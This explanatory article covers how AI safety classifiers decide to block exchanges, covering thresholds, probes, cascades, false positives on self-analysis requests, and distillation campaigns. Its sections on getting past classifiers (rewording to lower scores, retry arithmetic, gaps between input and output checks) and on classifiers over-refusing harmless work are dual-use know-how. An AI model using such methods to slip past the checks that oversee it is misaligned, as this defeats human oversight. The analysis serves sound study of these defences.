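# How reliably safety classifiers can be evaded, and why they mistake questions about the model itself for extraction attempts

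## What safety classifiers do and how they go wrong

A safety classifier is an automated system that determines whether to block an exchange between a user and an AI model. Some classifiers are separate programs, and others read the main model's internal signals. Developers use them with their most capable models, mostly to stop people from getting help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but also to keep competitors from using the model's answers to copy it. Classifiers miss some determined attackers and block some people who mean no harm, including people who only asked the model to explain itself.

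Suppose a developer uses Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to check expense claims. She wants an auditor to be able to follow each decision, so her software instructs the model to give a verdict on every claim, along with all the reasoning that led to it. The response comes back empty, with the label "reasoning_extraction". According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a documentation page for people who build on Claude, this label marks a request that the model reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer. Anthropic treats such a request as a sign of an extraction attempt, meaning an attempt to obtain a model's hidden reasoning, instructions or abilities through its answers. Anthropic is concerned about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers forbid competitors from doing this without permission.

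Our developer had no such plan. The offending line may have worked on an earlier model, since Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* advises developers switching to the new model to search their old instructions for anything that tells the model to show its thinking. She can still ask for a short explanation of each verdict and the evidence behind it, which is perhaps all the auditor needed.

### A separate system from the model

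Her refusal came from a classifier, not from the model itself. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's classifiers are smaller AI systems that check an interaction as it happens and block the response when they detect a potentially harmful request or output. A trained refusal is one the main model writes itself, because it has been trained to turn down certain requests. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's refusal reaches the developer's software as a special code, while the model's own refusal looks like any other text.

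The separation is easiest to see where a developer sells one model under two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as configurations of a single model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, which is for general use, has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. With the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic gave the less restricted version only to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence.

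A classifier may also react to text that the user didn't write. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page, says that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. For many flagged requests, Anthropic offers a fallback, which passes the request to another, usually less capable, model instead of refusing it. But for requests flagged as reasoning extraction, Anthropic recommends no fallback model and tells developers to change the wording.

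Models trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuse harmless ones that sound dangerous. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents about 16,000 such harmless requests, across 44 safety-related categories, for training models not to refuse them. An unnecessary refusal alone is therefore not evidence of a bad classifier, since the model itself may have refused.

The same caution applies to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should have prevented. Those safeguards may be the model's training, classifiers or both. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's models in August 2025, its jailbreak tests focused on "trained-in safeguards", and the Claude models did worse than OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini. Because the tests measured the models' own behavior, we can infer little from them about how hard it would be to get the same requests past a classifier.

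### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

Many classifiers give each exchange a score for how likely it is to be harmful. The developer picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every exchange that scores above it. A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier flags, and a missed attack, or false negative, is a harmful request or answer that it lets through.

Here are ten invented requests, as a classifier that looks for extraction attempts might score them on a scale from 0 to 1.

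| Score | Request | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Automated attempt to harvest the model's reasoning in bulk | Extraction attempt |
| 0.86 | Open demand for hidden reasoning, to train a rival model | Extraction attempt |
| 0.72 | Researcher asks for the full reasoning behind a failed test | Harmless |
| 0.63 | Thinly disguised attempt to harvest reasoning | Extraction attempt |
| 0.58 | Developer asks for the reasoning beside each expense verdict | Harmless |
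| 0.41 | Customer asks why the model advised against a loan | Harmless |
| 0.35 | Well-disguised attempt to harvest reasoning | Extraction attempt |
| 0.22 | User asks which languages the model can read | Harmless |
| 0.11 | User asks for help with a spreadsheet formula | Harmless |
| 0.04 | User asks for a translation of a menu | Harmless |

With the threshold at 0.80, the classifier flags the top two requests, both of them attacks, but misses the other two attacks. At 0.60 it catches a third attack but also blocks the researcher. The classifier's developer has to lower the threshold below 0.35 to catch the fourth. At 0.30 the classifier catches every attack but blocks the researcher, the expense-claims developer and the loan customer. Those are three of the six harmless requests, a false positive rate of 50%, which people confuse with the share of flags that are false, here three of seven,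 or 43%.

No threshold gets all ten right, because the well-disguised attack scores lower than three of the harmless requests. Moving the threshold only changes how the mistakes are divided between missed attacks and blocked harmless requests. To reduce both, the developer needs a classifier that more consistently scores attacks above harmless requests. An attacker tries to make the ranking worse by rewording his requests. If he can reword the 0.86 request until it scores 0.25, it will pass even the strictest of these thresholds. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 would catch it, but would also block people who ask which languages the model can read.

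Anthropic makes this trade on purpose. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so that disguised attacks are less likely to get through. For Fable 5 it made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" moved a conversation to a weaker model, although the same question soon got a normal answer again. Later that month Anthropic trained a new classifier against one particular jailbreak, and reported that it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more.

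That omission matters because a catch rate means very little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. A classifier can catch every attack by flagging everything. Both error rates need to be measured on the same system at the same setting, and developers do not always publish them that way.

Both figures are public for Anthropic's self-assessment technique, in which Claude rates the safety of its own conversation just after replying. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, on Fable 5 it picks up 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the catch rates are measured against another classifier, so they don't count attacks that fool both systems. Self-assessment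 marks conversations for later review and doesn't block them, so a mistaken flag harms the user much less than the empty response in the expense-claims case.

Here a false positive means a harmless request that the classifier flags, even if the classifier's rule covers it. The expense-claims developer meant no harm, so refusing her was a false positive. But someone who checks flags against Anthropic's rule would mark this one as correct, because she asked for exactly what the rule covers. An AI developer who counts false positives by the rule can therefore report a low rate while refusing many people with innocent purposes.

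### What people ask a model about itself

The expense-claims request is an example of a self-analysis request, in which a user asks a model to describe its own capabilities, reasoning, instructions or limits. Self-assessment is different because the developer, rather than the user, asks the model to rate a conversation. People make self-analysis requests to debug software, to check an answer before relying on it, to do research, or out of curiosity. The requests fall into five main kinds.

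- Capabilities. A user asks whether the model can read a scanned page, or which kinds of problem it tends to get wrong. Developers advertise much of this themselves.

- Reasons for an answer. A customer asks why the model recommended one contract over another. Anthropic expressly permits this, and suggests asking for a short explanation, the supporting evidence or a summary of the actions the model took.

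- The full reasoning trace. This is the working text that a model produces before its answer, in which it tries approaches and drops the ones that fail. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, developers see at most a summary of it, which a different model writes, and no setting returns the raw text.

- The system prompt, meaning the instructions that a developer gives the model before the user's first message. They may be a company's private work, and OpenAI's tests in 2025 included attempts to extract them. They may equally be public. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its own apps, and the programmer Simon Willison has used the published versions to compare one Fable release with the next.

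- The safeguards themselves. A user whose request has just failed asks what set off the block and how to avoid it next time. Anthropic already gives part of the answer by naming the policy area with many refusals. A precise account of where the threshold lies would be useful to an honest user and to an attacker alike.

In September 2024, users of OpenAI's o1 models said that the company was sending them warnings for asking about the models' reasoning trace. According to PC Gamer's *Please halt this activity*, one user claimed that using the words "reasoning trace" in a prompt was enough. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI, received a warning after telling the model *not* to tell him anything about its reasoning trace. These are users' accounts from the first weeks of a new product, and they don't establish how OpenAI's checks worked. But if Goodside's account is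 right, the system flagged a prompt that wasn't trying to extract the trace.

### Getting past once and getting past dependably

When discussing missed attacks, people often confuse whether an attacker can sometimes get past a classifier with whether he can do so reliably. A single success shows that evasion is possible, which hardly anyone in the field disputes. Anthropic writes that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. To evade a classifier reliably, an attacker has to succeed at a useful rate, on the requests he cares about, with a manageable amount of work, and before the developer notices him.

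If a jailbreak works once in a hundred tries and each try is independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). That is a serious vulnerability if he needs only one answer. But if his project needs twenty answers, he should expect to make about two thousand tries, which gives the developer two thousand chances to spot the pattern and close his account.

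A jailbreak's breadth matters as well as its success rate. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which only reach into the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour. The most serious is a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of forbidden requests. In the severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a technique scores low on ease of use if it takes skilled prompting and many retries, and high if it works on the first or second attempt.

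The distinction had practical consequences in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The controls stayed in place until 30 June. Anthropic described the jailbreak as minor, saying that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

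Anthropic had an obvious interest in interpreting the episode that way. Still, the Amazon result, as Anthropic describes it, shows that the safeguards failed on a particular kind of request. We would need further evidence to conclude that an attacker could use the same technique to complete a real operation.

That evidence comes largely from red-teaming, authorised attempts to break a system to expose its weaknesses. Anthropic stated at the end of June 2026 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. How reassuring that is depends on how many skilled people had tried, for how long, and with what access to the system.

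## How a deployed classifier reaches its verdict

The fullest public account of how safety classifiers work comes from two Anthropic papers, which describe designs for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither paper describes the classifier behind the "reasoning_extraction" label, which may work differently.

Suppose a school caretaker asks Claude which cleaning products he must never keep in the same cupboard, because he wants to put up a warning notice. A useful answer has to name products that give off poisonous gas when they mix. The classifier should let that answer through but stop someone who wants to make such a gas in quantity, even though the two exchanges will share many words.

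### From written rules to training examples

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules for what the classifiers should permit and restrict. Their example rules for chemical weapons permit explaining the properties of household chemicals, but restrict acquiring, purifying and scaling up the production of restricted chemicals.

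The developer uses those rules to make training examples, not to check the user's question when it arrives. A language model without any training to refuse writes requests that fall under each rule, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Software then expands the collection by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers added harmless requests from contractors and trained the classifiers, which are themselves language models, on the result.

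This makes the system quick to update, since the developer can edit a rule and generate new examples. It also means the classifiers learn what harmless requests look like from examples somebody thought to include. Sharma and colleagues found the rules for permitted content essential for limiting needless refusals. Their prototype, tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and they then expanded those rules considerably.

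### Stopping an answer halfway

The 2025 system used an input classifier, which read the user's question, and an output classifier, which read the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time as the model produced it.

At every token, the output classifier estimates how likely it is that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, given only the part written so far. Once the estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the answer. It can't take back words that the caretaker has already read, and it never finds out whether the next sentence would have been reassuring. The score that counts is therefore the highest one so far:

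score at token t = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)

where p is the estimate at each token. One consequence is that a long answer gives the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm than a short one. Stopping also depends on ordinary software working properly. During tests of the prototype, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

The researchers set the thresholds by trying many combinations for the two classifiers and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on refusals. Under one limit, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate in multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

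The improved version covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the work, notes that the difference was not statistically significant. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more compute than running it alone. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. So the 0.38-point increase that Anthropic usually quotes for this design applies to one fairly narrow set of rules.

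### Reading the answer beside the question

The output classifier received the model's answer but not the question. An answer such as "forty minutes on a low heat, then let it cool" could be part of a stew recipe or of instructions for making something dangerous, and the classifier could not distinguish the two. The input classifier had to assess the request without the answer, although the purpose of some requests only becomes clear once the model starts to respond. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that attackers had found ways to exploit both gaps.

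The researchers' remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the question. It first checks the caretaker's question alone. Then, as Claude writes, it rechecks the growing answer in small batches of tokens, each time with the whole conversation as context. This took no special training, because their existing input classifier worked well when given the answer too. Red-teamers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt.

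The exchange classifier made the safeguards about 50% more expensive because it ran a larger model on every answer, while the old output classifier had been a small model.

### Escalating doubtful exchanges

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a classifier that needs a lot of compute on all of them is wasteful. Cunningham and colleagues instead use a cascade, in which a first classifier that needs less compute scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a second, more compute-intensive classifier, which makes the decision. The developer can set the first classifier's threshold low, because a mistaken flag uses only a little extra compute and the user never notices it. The first classifier might well flag the caretaker's question, but he would still get his answer.

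In the researchers' first cascade, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much to run as the expensive one, which handled about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore cost about 43% as much as running the expensive classifier on everything, with 33% going to the cheap classifier and 10% to the expensive one. Because the cheap classifier ran on every exchange and accounted for 77% of the cascade's cost, any large further saving had to come from it. With help from newer models and other engineering improvements, the safeguards became 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier alone.

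### A linear probe on the model's activations

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer of its network and for every token. It uses them to work out the next token, and they normally have no further use. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns these numbers into an estimate of harm. For the token at position t, the formula is

pₜ = σ(w · aₜ + b)

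Here aₜ is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Training on labelled examples sets w and b. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Adding b gives a score called a logit, which can be any number. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the logit z into a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a logit of 2 gives 88%, and a logit of −4 gives about 2%.

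Because the model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A probe on every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need roughly 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

One difficulty in training a probe is that each training example has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Two exchanges might open with the same question about cleaning products, and only one might go on to something dangerous. If every token counts equally in training, the probe's score for that shared opening drifts toward 50%, even though the opening is harmless.

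The researchers therefore weighted each token in proportion to eᶻ, where z is its logit. A token with a logit of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a logit of −3. Training therefore barely penalizes a low score on the innocent opening of an exchange that later turns harmful, but it heavily penalizes a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange. The heavy penalty is appropriate because, in use, a single flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

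The probe averages its logits over 16 tokens at a time during training and uses a running average in deployment. The caretaker's answer may well contain the name of a poisonous gas, but that word is less likely to set off the probe if the words around it are about cupboards and ventilation.

On a set of recorded attacks, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier that Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason not to refuse requests based on the probe alone.

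### Combining the two scores

In the final design, the probe scores every exchange while Claude writes. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the external classifier, again built from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Suppose the probe gives the caretaker's exchange a logit of 2, enough to escalate it, and the external classifier gives it −4. The combined logit is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−4) = −0.7, which is a probability of about 33%. If the developer has set the final threshold at 50%, the caretaker gets his notice. If the external classifier had given a logit of 1 instead, the combined logit would have been 1.55, or about 82%, and the system would have stopped the answer. The weights are Anthropic's, but the scores and the threshold are invented.

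Combining the probe with the external classifier works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. On the recorded attacks, the probe and the external classifier ranked exchanges less similarly than two external classifiers did.

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores traffic without acting on its verdicts. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges would have gone ahead.

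### What the cost and refusal figures count

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The costs below are for the safeguards alone, with the older pair of classifiers set at 100.

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on everything | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% |
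| Probe, then probe and external classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper's 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Relative to the older pair, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with the 23.7% that the first system added on an earlier model.

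The improvement in refusals is much less certain. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is an increase over the model's own refusals, in a sample of conversations, under rules about chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the newer system flagged, and a single conversation can contain many queries. When Anthropic ran its own version of the older design on production traffic, it refused 0.073%, which makes the drop to 0.050% a little under a third. Even that comparison is loose, because the older classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the newer ones guarded Sonnet 4.5, whose users may have asked for different things.

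Anthropic also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper counts every query, so some of those 500 flags in a million may have been correct. This distinction matters for differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point in refusal rates, but not for the large saving in compute. The table shows the final system refusing slightly more than the two designs just before it.

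### What Google and OpenAI have published

Google DeepMind has published a similar design, in which probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings shaped the probes now running in Gemini. The study covers users' inputs and leaves the model's answers for later work.

Google's cascade has two thresholds. The probe clears exchanges that score below the lower one and flags those that score above the higher one. A language model classifies the rest, about 8% of the total in one version. Google's probe can therefore flag a request on its own, whereas Anthropic's system always adds the external classifier's score before it refuses.

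Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones. If a probe averages its scores over a whole document, a harmful passage of ten tokens in a document of ten thousand gets a thousandth of the weight. If it uses only the highest score, it loses the protection against isolated spikes that Anthropic gets from averaging. The probe they selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

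The Google paper combines false positives and missed attacks on test data into one weighted error score, in which false positives on ordinary, non-cyber requests count most. That score is reasonable for choosing between probes, but it isn't comparable to Anthropic's 0.05% of live traffic.

OpenAI describes its classifiers mostly in words. Cunningham and colleagues quote the GPT-5 system card, which describes a two-stage system whose fast first classifier checks only whether the content relates to biology. A topic is probably easier to recognize than a jailbreak, but this approach also sends harmless biology content, such as students' homework, to the second stage. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse. It is also stricter with accounts it considers higher risk, so the same request may be treated differently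 depending on who sends it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also describes automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across several conversations, which a classifier that scores one exchange at a time would miss.

*Path to Astra* doesn't report what share of traffic these classifiers escalate or their refusal rate in production. It reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, but presents that figure as evidence of the model's own training. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also leave out the production classifiers. An outsider can't tell from these numbers how often OpenAI's classifiers stop harmless work.

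### What the user and the developer see

When one of Anthropic's classifiers refuses a request, the developer's software receives a normal response with HTTP status code 200, which means the request succeeded, according to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*. A developer who only monitors errors may not notice that her users are getting empty answers.

The response can carry one of five category labels, for cyberattacks, biology, the development of competing AI models, reasoning extraction and other harms. Some refusals have no category. An older version of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* documentation showed a refusal with no label and warned developers that they would have to write their own message to the user. A refusal can also arrive partway through an answer, in which case Anthropic advises developers to discard the unfinished text.

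If the developer has turned on fallback, the system can automatically retry the request on another model. She can use the model Anthropic recommends for that category or list up to three of her own choosing. The response includes the name of the model that answered. If the classifier stops an answer while it is appearing on the user's screen, the fallback model continues from the text already shown.

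After a flag triggers a fallback, the system sends later requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered, for about an hour. Anthropic does this to avoid paying for an attempt that would probably fail again. If the caretaker's question about chemicals triggers a fallback, his next question, about how large to print the notice, may also go to the weaker model, even though no classifier flagged it.

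Without fallback, the effect can be worse. Anthropic warns developers that refusals will continue unless they remove or reword the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the conversation. This is probably because the developer's software sends the earlier conversation with each new turn, so a classifier that reads the whole exchange receives the flagged passage again, even if the new question is innocent.

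OpenAI's users may see a pause instead. Astra has a separate monitor for unauthorized actions by the model itself. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before work continues. For developers who use the model through their own software, the task stops. OpenAI warns that its checks may interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

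Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before the model has written anything, if they fall under biology, competing AI models or reasoning extraction. The developer with the expense claims would therefore pay for her empty response. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. It chose these categories because, as of September 2026, it measured "low volumes of false positives" in them. It gives no number and doesn't say whether it counts false positives by its own rule, which would leave out the developer's refusal.

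## What extraction attempts look like

Developers often distill their own models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that Google makes its faster, cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones. She says academics often distill commercial models too. People in the field mostly accept this as long as the new model doesn't compete with the original. Whether distillation is allowed therefore depends on who is asking and what they will do with the answers, and it's rarely possible to tell either from a prompt.

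### What an extractor can use

Answers are the simplest thing to collect. The extractor sends the model (the "teacher") a large number of questions, stores the answers and trains its own model (the "student") to produce the same text. This is much cheaper than paying experts to write training examples.

A reasoning trace usually teaches the student more than the answer alone does. Suppose pens cost $3 and notepads cost $5, and Anna spends $35 on nine items. How many notepads did she buy? The answer is 4. A student trained on only the answer could learn a bad rule that happens to fit, such as subtracting the price of a notepad from the number of items. The trace might show that nine pens would cost $27, which is $8 less than she spent, and that each notepad bought instead of a pen adds $2, so she must have bought four.

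In the usual form of training, the student's error on one example is

error = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

where pₜ is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's token at position t, given the question and all the earlier tokens. Training reduces this error. With the bare answer there is only about one term in the sum. The trace adds several dozen, and most of them are fairly easy to learn because each step follows from the one before. Real traces also contain wrong turns, from which a student may learn to notice and abandon a bad approach.

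Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that reasoning is especially valuable because a model uses it in nearly every task. Anthropic also found in its own research that a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contained little about either. That finding concerns distillation in general, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from reasoning traces rather than answers.

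An extractor can also use the teacher model as a grader. In reinforcement learning, the student model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A good grader is valuable because it corrects the student's mistakes, which may differ from the teacher's. A judgment can be as short as a single number, and a request for one may look to a classifier just like a schoolteacher asking for help with marking essays.

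A system prompt is different because a rival can use it without training a model. One answer that reveals the prompt would be enough for another app maker to paste it into its own product. The prompt wouldn't carry over the original model's abilities, though, so a weaker model would still give weaker results.

### Keeping the reasoning out of sight

When OpenAI released its o1 models in September 2024, it withheld their raw reasoning traces. According to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Has Threatened to Ban Users* (2024), OpenAI wanted to keep the unedited text for its own use, partly to monitor the model. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

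Within about a week of o1's release, users reported getting emails from OpenAI that threatened them with losing access to the model. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, managed Mozilla's programs that pay people for finding security flaws in AI. In a thread on OpenAI's own forum, *Flagged for potentially violating our usage policy*, one person complained of "lots of false positives" but gave no count. Users claimed in PC Gamer's report that certain words were enough to set off a warning. If so, OpenAI was judging single messages by their wording. A company that collects reasoning traces in bulk could easily avoid such a check by rewording its prompts, while a curious user would have no reason to reword his and would get the warning.

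Google, like Anthropic, normally shows a summary instead of the reasoning trace. For the notepad question, a summary might read "compared the total with the price of nine pens". That would help someone check the answer, but it would leave out most of the steps that a student model would train on.

Anthropic also encrypts the reasoning trace. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further restriction that applies to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on several models and to all accounts on the newest ones. If a developer's software changes earlier parts of a conversation, the request now fails unless the developer agrees to let the model continue without its previous reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that developers have legitimate reasons for such changes. Programs that shorten long conversations are probably the most common kind that will need rewriting.

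### The campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly bought it through resellers.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought | Anthropic's grounds for naming it |
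|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and answers to political questions that would satisfy censors | Request records that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, vision and the use of software tools; later, reasoning traces | Request records that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Request records, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its published product plans |

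All these figures are Anthropic's own. The company also says that it matched internet addresses and that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their services. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly by the time TechInformed published its report.

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at about 1% of the total, but it included the request that most resembles self-analysis. According to Anthropic, the prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed and write it out step by step. An auditor or a puzzled customer might ask for the same thing in almost the same words. A student model can train on these steps even if they don't match the original hidden trace, as long as they are sound and lead to the right answer.

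A campaign can be large without its individual accounts being unusually busy. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News (*Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*) that the campaigns lasted from weeks to months. Over thirty days, 670 exchanges would be about 22 a day, a normal amount for someone who uses Claude at work.

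### What one message can't show

Anthropic gives an example prompt, similar to those used in these campaigns, in which the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights supported by "complete and transparent reasoning". Anthropic accepts that the prompt may look harmless by itself, but says the pattern becomes clear when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

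Repetition alone isn't suspicious. The expense-claims developer's software sends the same instruction with every claim, and with a large enough customer it would send tens of thousands of near-identical prompts, all from her own account and paid for with her own card. In a distillation campaign, accounts that supposedly belong to strangers send variations of one prompt at coordinated times, and some share a means of payment.

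The table below sets out signals that Anthropic and US security agencies have described. The innocent explanations are invented.

| Where it appears | Signal | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One message | Request to write out the reasoning in full | A developer is looking for a bug |
| One message | Request to grade an answer against set criteria | A schoolteacher is marking essays |
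| One account | Maximum use as soon as the account opens | A company has moved a finished product from another supplier |
| One account | Far more use than the subscription normally gets | A programmer runs long jobs overnight |
| Several accounts | Shared payment method | An employer pays for its staff |
| Several accounts | Synchronized traffic | One company's offices run the same nightly job |
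| Several accounts | Variations of one prompt, all testing one ability | A class is doing the same exercise |

A classifier that reads one exchange at a time can use only the signals in the first two rows, which are probably the easiest to explain innocently. The signals that link accounts are stronger evidence, especially when several occur together, but a developer can find them only by keeping and comparing records. This is one reason Anthropic gave for storing all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic.

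Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to get Gemini to reveal its full reasoning. The only instruction Google quotes is about which language the model should think in, and a user who works in Korean might well ask for something similar. The breadth of the questions suggested to Google that the campaign was an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognized the attack in real time, but doesn't say whether they detected it from single prompts or from the pattern across many.

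Some extractors can use ordinary prompts. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Because the requests came from real people who wanted answers, even a perfect classifier that checked each message separately would have found nothing wrong with most of them.

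*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a gray market that sells access to American models in China, sometimes for 70 to 90% less than the official price. Its customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Some resellers also sell records of these customers' conversations to AI laboratories. If Anthropic closes a reseller's accounts, it cuts off the students along with the distillers. The students were breaking Anthropic's regional rules, but most of them probably had no part in copying the model.

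Volume per account varies widely too. In the campaign Anthropic attributes to the electronics company Xiaomi, some 1,500 accounts sent about 400,000 requests over 20 days, or about 13 per account per day. On the busiest day of a campaign it attributes to Alibaba, the average was around 860 requests per account. A per-account limit strict enough to stop the Xiaomi accounts would also stop many ordinary customers.

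An AI company that suspects distillation can make its answers worse instead of refusing, which is harder for the user to notice. The NSA, CISA and FBI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), recommend that AI companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that Google already has real-time defenses that can make a student model perform worse. A false positive could be worse for the user than an empty response, because the expense-claims developer would notice missing answers but might never find out that she had received slightly worse ones.

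### How much distillation matters

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. In February 2026 it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work and was using "new, obfuscated methods" to avoid detection, according to Taipei Times (2026). By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, more than nine times the total it had reported in February.

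These numbers measure the extractors' effort, but not how much their models improved. Klein told Fox News that Anthropic couldn't precisely quantify the gains, though he called them "meaningful" and "substantial". Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, but that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they were keeping up with American ones. She also pointed to the skill of Chinese researchers and to other ways of stealing secrets.

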